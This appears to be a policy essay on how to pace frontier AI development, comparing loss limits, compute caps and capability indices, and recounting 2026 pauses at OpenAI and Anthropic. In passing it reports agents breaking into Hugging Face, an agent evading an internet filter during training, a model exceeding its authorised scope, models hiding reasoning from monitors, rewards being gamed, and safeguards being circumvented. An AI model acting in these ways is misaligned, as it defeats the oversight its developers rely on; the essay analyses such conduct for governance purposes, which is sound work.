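There may not be much time to decide. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer rate, compared with almost three years at the older one. Pachocki attributes the steeper fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to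 automation, though AI has helped design the most recent models.

### Equal loss, unequal models

Pachocki acknowledges that loss doesn't measure progress made after pretraining. When a model learns to reason in writing before it answers, it can do far more, but its log-perplexity doesn't fall. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that OpenAI's own chart places GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 close together, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable.

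Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, addressed this problem in his reply to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he considers it insufficient as a limit. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports his figures, which compare loss with Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's capability index, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

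| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the stronger o3. The index rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while loss hardly changed. If Anthropic's version has the same scale as Epoch's, that rise is about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

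Kaplan warns that a limit on loss could also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. As evidence that better pretraining can help, he cites Anthropic's automated ratings of misaligned behaviour, which fell from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. This evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly acknowledges, because models that are better at recognising tests may behave better only while being tested.

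Pachocki could reply that reinforcement learning needs a good base model. GPT-4 could already reason step by step, which led OpenAI to train for that ability. If each base model can improve only so much after pretraining, a limit on loss would eventually limit the capabilities that later training can add. But nobody knows how much a given base model can improve, and the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 suggests that it is a lot.

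Loss can also fall without a matching gain in measured ability. The sharp change in OpenAI's curve in early 2026 has no counterpart in two composite indices. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional tokens. A model might become much better at predicting one token at a time without improving as much at using a long chain of reasoning. METR published this as a hypothesis in a research note, a format it reviews less thoroughly than its main reports.

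### Comparing one company with another

A limit for a whole industry needs numbers that mean the same thing at every company. Log-perplexity depends on the held-out text, the model's training data, and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Longer tokens are usually harder to predict, but there are fewer of them. Suppose one model has a log-perplexity of 0.80 with tokens that average 4 bytes, and another has 0.90 with tokens that average 4.8 bytes. The first model looks better per token. Researchers can account for token length by converting both figures to bits per byte, which means dividing by the natural logarithm of 2 and then by the average number of bytes per token. The first model scores 0.289 bits per byte and the second 0.271, so the second is the better predictor.

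Microsoft has shown that two companies can make a direct comparison. thezvi quotes its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as saying that MAI-2 Base, a Microsoft model, scored 0.819 on OpenAI's held-out data, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The companies use the same tokenizer, and OpenAI permitted the test. Suleyman called this access a special case and suggested bits per byte and other datasets for wider comparisons. Google and Anthropic would probably be reluctant to accept a limit measured on a rival's private code.

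A neutral body could hold a secret collection of text and run every company's base models on it. The calculation takes little compute, but the body would need direct access to the base models, which companies usually keep to themselves. It would also have to know that it had the strongest model.

A developer close to the limit would want its loss to look high. It could leave the kinds of text it expected in the test out of pretraining, then teach the same material later and call it fine-tuning. Pachocki himself notes that new algorithms can blur the line between stages of training. Testing the finished model wouldn't fully solve this, because training a model to act as an assistant often makes it worse at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan also expects developers to game loss once it becomes a target.

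Comparisons within one company can also go wrong. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, an uncorrected score of 0.90 would correspond to about 0.855 on the old scale. That difference is more than half the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so part of the apparent standstill between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 could be a measurement error. The tokenizer change wouldn't explain why o3 is so much stronger than GPT-4o if those two share a tokenizer.

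According to thezvi, Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about the scaling of AI, worried on X that the shape of the whole curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of held-out data. Results from several companies on a larger, shared collection of text would help settle the question.

### What does 0.70 mean?

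Developers can't tell what a model can do from its value alone, even if they measure that value perfectly. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on X, in response to OpenAI's chart, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. Pachocki agrees that this was not at all clear in advance. He rightly presents that uncertainty as a reason for caution about the next values, but it also means that developers have no good way to choose the first limit. A dangerous ability might appear at 0.74 or at 0.64, and the chart gives little reason to expect one rather than the other.

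The link between loss and ability may also be weaker than it looks on the chart. thezvi accepts that the model with a loss of 0.76 brought progress in mathematics but doubts that this shows the lower loss caused it, since almost everything about AI models has improved over time.

An average over all tokens can also hide the abilities that matter most. Suppose one in 100,000 tokens in a collection of text concerns a particular method of attack, and a model's average error on those tokens falls from 5 to 1. Its overall log-perplexity falls by only 0.00004. The average can hide failures in long pieces of work too, since a single wrong token can make a 10,000-token program useless while barely changing the program's average error.

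The scale also has an unknown floor. Even an ideal predictor couldn't foresee every token, because people make choices that the preceding text doesn't determine. Log-perplexity is therefore the sum of the text's unpredictability and the model's avoidable error. Only the avoidable error can shrink, and nobody knows how large it is.

Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.76 to 0.68. If the floor is 0.50, its avoidable error falls from 0.26 to 0.18, or by about 31 percent. If the floor is 0.65, the avoidable error falls from 0.11 to 0.03, or by about 73 percent. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. The same reduction in loss would then add more danger near the floor, and a limit set only slightly too low could allow a far more dangerous model than intended. A limit below the floor would never take effect because no model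 could reach it.

### Compute, indices and the speed of research

Three other measures also avoid tying a limit to one fixed task set: training compute, a composite index of benchmark scores, and the speed of a company's AI research. An index still needs tasks, but its maintainers can replace them without changing the scale.

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
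| Log-perplexity | Better base models, whether from more compute or better methods | Gains from reinforcement learning, tools and harnesses | A neutral tester with the base model and secret text |
| Training compute | Very large training runs, even before they begin | Better algorithms and data | Governments and cloud providers, from chips and power use |
| Composite index | Measured gains from any stage of training | Skills outside its benchmarks | Outsiders for public models; testers with access for internal ones |
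| Speed of AI research | Faster progress, including from AI's own work | How dangerous current models already are | Testers with deep access to a company's data and staff |

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed limiting the training of any one system to 10²⁷ operations and capping how fast a system may run. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, and an inspector doesn't need access to the model's answers. If the training cap counts every stage of training, it also covers reinforcement learning, which a limit on loss doesn't.

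Models keep getting better for the same compute, which weakens a compute cap. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. Aguirre's training cap would have been at least ten times too high to stop any of those. The cap would also loosen every year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a range of around 2 to 22 months for halving the compute that a given level of performance requires. At the eight months that Raffel cites, a fixed cap allows the equivalent of eight times as much training after two years. The factor is about 4,000 if halving takes 2 months and about 2 if it takes 22.

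In a post on X that thezvi quotes, Tenobrus, a member of METR's staff speaking personally, wasn't sure that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains are a large part of what is speeding up AI research. Perplexity falls whether a developer improves a base model with more chips or with a better algorithm.

A compute cap would still slow developers down. The same study found that growth in compute had contributed even more than better algorithms to the progress it covered. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that companies that gave up a large share of their compute would lose less ground than people might expect, because each step up in capability requires multiplying the compute used. If compute normally grows fivefold a year, a developer that gives up half of its compute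 falls only about five months behind where it would have been.

Composite indices reflect capability gains made after pretraining. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that, on three of the four measures it examined, reasoning models brought a one-time jump followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. Pretraining loss would not have reflected most of that change.

But an index is less precise than loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-5.2 at 152 (confidence interval 149 to 157) and Gemini 3 Pro at 154 (about 152 to 158). If developers had agreed to stop at 155, an auditor couldn't have said with confidence that either model was below the limit. The interval for GPT-5.2 is eight points wide, which is about six months of progress.

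The speed of AI research relates most closely to Pachocki's main worry, that AI will improve itself faster than people can follow, but it's also the hardest to measure, even with unusual access. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as finding that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

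The cause of the speed-up is harder to establish. METR thinks AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of it. In a 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration might instead be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI, and not mainly the result of AI helping with research. Progress at each company sped up once. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Anyone applying a threshold for automation would have to address this dispute, which wouldn't affect a threshold for faster progress from any cause.

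Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to settle how much its research has accelerated, although METR could disclose in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) where its conclusions depended on redacted material. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but it makes research speed a poor basis for a limit that rivals are supposed to check. People also disagree about what the METR report implies. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks it shows that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

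Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Outside evaluators working inside the company would monitor them. The figures would help outsiders judge changes in the pace of development, but none measures how capable a model is.

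Using a limit on research speed as a completion criterion also creates a problem once a developer stops its capability work. Its measured progress drops to zero, which is below any threshold, so it could start again at once unless the earlier result still stood under the rule.

### When to test

Loss can't replace a task set for a developer that wants a particular result. The developer with 200 maintenance jobs wants working software, not a log-perplexity of 0.70, and it can find out whether a model delivers working software only by giving the model maintenance work.

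A measure without tasks, such as log-perplexity, is more useful to a developer that fears stronger models. The developer could run its full set of dangerous-capability tests each time log-perplexity fell by 0.02, which at the recent pace would be about every seven weeks. False alarms would do little harm. GPT-4.5, a weaker model, would have triggered a round of tests it perhaps didn't need, and development would then have continued. But the rule would need a second trigger, such as a doubling of the compute used for reinforcement learning, because the drop of 0.002 between GPT-4o and o3 would not have triggered any tests.

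There is also a case for using loss as a backstop. Developers could agree not to train any base model below a chosen loss, even if no test found a danger. This would give some protection against dangers that nobody had thought to test for and against models that fail tests on purpose, because measuring loss doesn't require anyone to draw out a model's abilities. The value would be partly arbitrary, as speed limits on roads are, and developers would need other limits for gains after pretraining. In a post that thezvi quotes, Cotra sees a similar role for perplexity, calling it "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible schemes for pacing AI.

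Kaplan suggests combining composite indices, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors based in the company. He also suggests a delay before a company uses a new model internally to build the next one. This combination is harder to agree on than a single number, but it would be much harder for a developer to get around.

Pachocki's limit would still need tasks, because developers have to know when they have reached the milestone that lifts it. To show that a new monitor works, they would have to plant examples of misbehaviour and count how many it catches. Even if it caught them all, they would know much less about other kinds of misbehaviour, or about models that had learned to hide it. Kaplan acknowledges that stronger base models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1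 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked. He still thinks monitors can catch specific acts, such as escaping a sandbox or tampering with a test, if developers strengthen the monitors along with the models. The people who write the tests for those monitors would largely decide when capability work could resume.

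## Would a developer stop when the criterion is met?

No major developer has adopted a completion criterion, so the nearest evidence comes from pause triggers. In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether Astra, a model it was preparing to sell, had reached the Critical cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework.

### The Astra decision

OpenAI had already stopped some work for another reason. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then let the work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

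On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, bases this conclusion on recent test results and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls and continued work that did. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers on 3 September, but limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

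The designation rested on several kinds of evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer once the browser opened a file.

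Under OpenAI's framework, the halt on a Critical model lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In its post of 1 September, OpenAI announced the Critical designation, described the safeguards and judged them sufficient for release. Read literally, the required halt ended as soon as it began. The large training run had restarted four days before the post.

OpenAI can fairly reply that it restricted work on Astra without waiting for the designation, 25 days before it was sure. It reports "great cost and delays to frontier research", and monitoring alone adds an estimated 20 percent to the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) that it covers. A company that only wanted to continue could have asked for more tests in August instead of restricting work.

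Critics had already complained that OpenAI postponed defining the Critical standard, and the framework has no figure for how well safeguards must work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and other safeguards back up the refusals. But OpenAI decided this was enough when it already had a model to release, and anyone who wanted a higher rate, such as 99 percent, had no published rule to cite.

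One of the new safeguards is a better stopping rule than the framework's because it sets a deadline and puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. If monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. But the rule stops only a single activity, not a research programme, so OpenAI gives up fairly little by obeying it.

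### The pauses that followed

In late September OpenAI stopped work again. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for how well it stayed within its authorised scope.

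GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it is at the Critical level for cybersecurity and is OpenAI's first public model at the High level for AI self-improvement, one step below Critical. OpenAI responded to these ratings with wider monitoring and stricter filters, and made the model available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it costs 20 percent less per input and output token than GPT-6 Astra. Less than three months after the first Critical designation, OpenAI was treating the rating as manageable and selling a Critical-rated model widely.

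No threshold triggered Anthropic's delay. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that no security incident or credible suspicion of one had led to the decision, and quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic acted "proactively". Small-scale research continued. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic will wait longer if the improvements aren't good enough by January.

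| What stopped | When | Immediate cause | Preset criterion or judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models for release | Two weeks after the July break-in | The Hugging Face incident | Judgement |
| Astra work that missed the new security controls | From 7 August | Possible Critical cyber capability | Preset threshold, applied before OpenAI was sure |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The incident and the doubts about Astra | Mostly judgement |
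| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | From late September | An agent that got past an internet filter | Judgement |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Poor results on staying within authorised scope | Judgement |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | November to January, or later | A wish for better security and alignment | Judgement |

In August, the preset threshold gave OpenAI a reason to act within a day. In most of the other cases, the companies responded to something that had gone wrong or decided that they weren't ready. That is to their credit, and it suggests that a short stop doesn't always require a criterion. But a company that pauses on its own judgement can also decide for itself when to resume, and all of these stops were meant to be temporary.

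### Why commitments bend

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay would erase almost half of a leading developer's lead over its nearest American rival. A developer that stopped after meeting a completion criterion would lose the whole lead by spring and might fall behind Chinese developers within a year. The pauses of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of whether a company would accept that much larger loss.

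OpenAI's framework explicitly allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that attackers will use the unprotected model, so strict safeguards on another model achieve little.

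The clause makes some sense for release, where a dangerous ability may already be available to anyone. It is a weaker reason to resume development, because a stronger model adds a danger that the rival's model didn't. OpenAI didn't invoke the clause in its August and September posts on Astra, so it doesn't explain how quickly the company resumed. A similar clause would probably make a completion criterion ineffective, because some rival will nearly always be close to passing the developer that has stopped.

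Anthropic had made the firmest pledge to pause, but it dropped that pledge. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing whenever it lacked the required safeguards. Semafor reported that under the version that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones become less able to do useful safety research.

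The argument is serious, but it applies to almost any promise to stop in a competitive industry, and Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the promise. What had changed was that models were closer to the thresholds. Nine months later the company voluntarily delayed pretraining, which counts against the view that it had simply lost interest in slowing down. But it could choose how long to delay, whereas the old pledge would have tied the length of the delay to the safeguards.

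A developer can also soften a pledge by making it depend on its rivals. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if all its rivals did too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a very critical commentary, says Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge because at least one rival would refuse. That month, Scientific American quoted a sceptic who thought China was irrelevant because "Elon Musk would never slow down."

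The companies also assess themselves, and the people who decide know better than anyone how much stopping would set back their work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Such setbacks could affect how either company interprets an ambiguous test, even if it is honest. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei himself wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

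### Pausing together

If the main obstacle is that a developer would have to stop alone, the obvious remedy is for several to stop at once. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a five-step scheme for this. A model "fails" an evaluation under the scheme when it shows a dangerous capability.

1. Developers, or outsiders, evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses certain research and development.
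3. The developer notifies the others, and they pause related work too.
4. The developers analyse the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. They resume the paused work only once they reach agreed safety thresholds.

If this scheme had been in force in August 2026, OpenAI's finding about Astra would have gone to Anthropic, Google and the rest, and each would have paused training that was likely to produce similar cyber capabilities. A developer with a three-month lead would still have had that lead when work resumed, so it would have had less reason to hide a bad result or test half-heartedly. Its rivals would have borne much of the burden, though, and might have asked for proof that the danger was real.

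Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pause, in order of increasing strength. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, or all hire the same auditor and stop when any of their models fails. In the strongest version, the law requires the evaluations and the pause. Versions based on agreement may conflict with competition law, because companies that agree to hold back products can look like a cartel. Amodei raised the same difficulty in his September essay, writing that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

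His first step, which needs no such permission, was to place outside evaluators permanently inside each company. They would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine training pipelines as well as finished models. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to this. But thezvi reports that companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect. An evaluator with somewhat less access could still confirm when a training run started, but would need much more access to judge whether the model was safe enough for the run to start.

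### Two proposals from November

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation on companies at or near the frontier, which Mynavi News describes in detail:

1. Companies must assess risks when they begin to train a frontier model and when they begin to use it internally, as well as before general release. They must also disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or third parties they license, test models and audit companies. Authorities can block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
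3. Independent evaluators get access close to that of employees.
4. A company waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
5. Authorities can block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching safety and security.

An agency would set the thresholds, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Federal law would be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and a company that obeyed it could still be liable for harm caused by carelessness. Anthropic had been less ambitious in private, according to Tech Trenches. A draft bill it circulated in Congress, which leaked in October, would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only by showing an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death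 or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, though an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change that part.

thezvi supports much of the plan but doubts that risk reports and audits would have teeth. A company that wanted to satisfy the letter of the law could write a report for the regulator and keep a different document for its real decisions. He also wants to know who would judge whether a report was good enough.

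The waiting period is the most concrete principle. Anthropic is trying a version of 14 days, during which it uses a new frontier model for safety and security work but not for research on more capable successors. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor, as described in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A simple model gives a rough idea of its effect. Suppose AI does all the research, and progress is proportional to the capability C of the newest model that the company may use, which finished training a time *w* ago:

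dC/dt = k · C(t − w)

Capability then grows exponentially at a rate *r* that satisfies r = k · e^(−rw). The table gives the resulting doubling times for a slow loop and a fast one. Without a wait, capability would double every four months in the slow loop and every month in the fast one.

| Wait | Doubling time, slow loop | Doubling time, fast loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 1 month |
| 14 days | 4.3 months | 1.3 months |
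| 60 days | 5.2 months | 2.0 months |
| 90 days | 5.7 months | 2.4 months |
| 9 months | 8.4 months | 4.3 months |

A wait of the same length slows progress more when the loop is fast, which supports the comparison with a control rod. Anthropic's 14-day wait would barely slow today's progress. The effect would also be smaller wherever people still do much of the research, because they can keep working during the wait. Capability keeps doubling in every row of the table, so a waiting period can give people time to study each model but doesn't stop development.

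On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's alternative. They want limits, which could change over time, on superintelligence relative to people, and they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the test would be whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, with other evaluations, and concedes that applying the standards will take some judgement.

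Altman and Brockman's main reason for shared standards is that OpenAI makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals are equally careful. They say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". If this is right, common standards would reduce the competitive disadvantage of the next pause and therefore make it more likely. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would verify that developers respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. According to Diario TI, the two essays differ mainly in who decides, with Amodei relying on the law and Altman and Brockman on an agreement among developers.

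### Limiting the chips

A promise to stop would matter less if a developer, or a country, lacked the hardware to break it. Training a frontier model spreads one calculation across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, while running a finished model takes far fewer. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2024) discusses chips that could communicate at high speed only within a small, fixed group. Buyers could use them to run AI models but would struggle to train a very large one.

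Reinforcement learning weakens this plan because much of it consists of running a model many times and scoring the results, which small groups of chips can do. The restriction also wouldn't affect chips that companies already own. It would probably work better against new competitors than against OpenAI or Anthropic, unless governments also required the big developers to replace or register their existing hardware.

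Amodei supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and thezvi lists three bills that he endorses for this purpose: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Such controls could lengthen the American lead and so make a pause easier, but they don't oblige any American company to use the extra time to pause.

### Can outsiders see a pause?

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and nobody outside will see the run begin. Tech Trenches concludes that the company is the only source for both the plan and the delay. The same commentary found the delay in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, as a risk for investors, five weeks before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. Since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties, its writer believes that the company really did move something. (Anthropic's shares closed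 15.9 percent higher on the day of the essay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay.)

Developers can make a waiting period easier to check by filing a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor, as annawang (2026) suggests in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a post written before Amodei's essay. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model in training, and a hash is a short fingerprint computed from its exact weights. Staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days after the filing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. An auditor who later found a model in use inside the company could compute its hash and look up its filing date.

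Changing even one weight would change the hash, so a developer couldn't file one model and run another. It could still run a model it had never filed, and an auditor would need records of what ran on the company's computers to catch that. annawang would let developers continue training a checkpoint during the wait. If training had to pause, they would take out fewer checkpoints for testing, and improvements in their methods would pile up and arrive all at once when training resumed. That is a sensible compromise for a waiting period, but a completion criterion has to stop the training too, so its auditor would have to watch the computers indefinitely.

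### Regulators and rivals

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the off switch. Freedom Bunker also reports his complaint that big developers would write the rules and then shut out smaller ones. The complaint has some merit, because a company that has just raised $81 billion can handle audits and a 90-day wait far more easily than a newcomer. Anthropic's June framework tried to limit the burden. It covered only developers that trained models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*.

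The US government had already shown in June how such power can go wrong. After Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals from that model and from Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply and couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone. Fable 5 stayed offline for more than two weeks. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the government acted on criteria the public had never seen. Anthropic maintained that other available models could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed.

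Rasser (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion to Le Pogam in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. He argues that, without a proper agency, officials acted on private claims that nobody had validated, which is already a form of capture. He would create an agency by statute, with its own emergency powers and protections against industry influence. His argument is persuasive for temporary orders, because an agency that blocks the wrong model can reverse its decision within weeks. An agency that enforced a completion criterion would need a much better test, or a reliable way to reopen a bad decision, because its mistakes would otherwise last.

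If one developer stops, rivals at home or abroad may continue. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown and Chinese state media called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Amodei replies that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can restrict China's chips in the meantime. thezvi thinks the lead is even larger. Either way, developers can use up a lead only once, so it allows a delay of some months but not a permanent stop, which would require an agreement that included the rivals.

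### Conditions for going on

All these proposals state what developers must do before they continue. Under coordinated pausing, they resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Under Amodei's principles, they train the next model after a wait and with the safeguards its capability requires. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that OpenAI's limits could rise as people become more capable and have more reason to trust the safeguards. Infobae's *Debemos garantizar que las personas sigan teniendo el control* (2026) describes his idea as an expanding mechanism rather than a fixed ceiling.

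Altman expects that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. An answer could serve as a completion criterion, but he doesn't offer one. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future. This is also a condition rather than an end point, because it permits superintelligence under human control.

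Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely and adds in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", as quoted by WPXI. This is the closest he comes to a stopping criterion, and he names no test result that would change his mind. thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei expects Anthropic to notice if it is wrong, and asks whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined.
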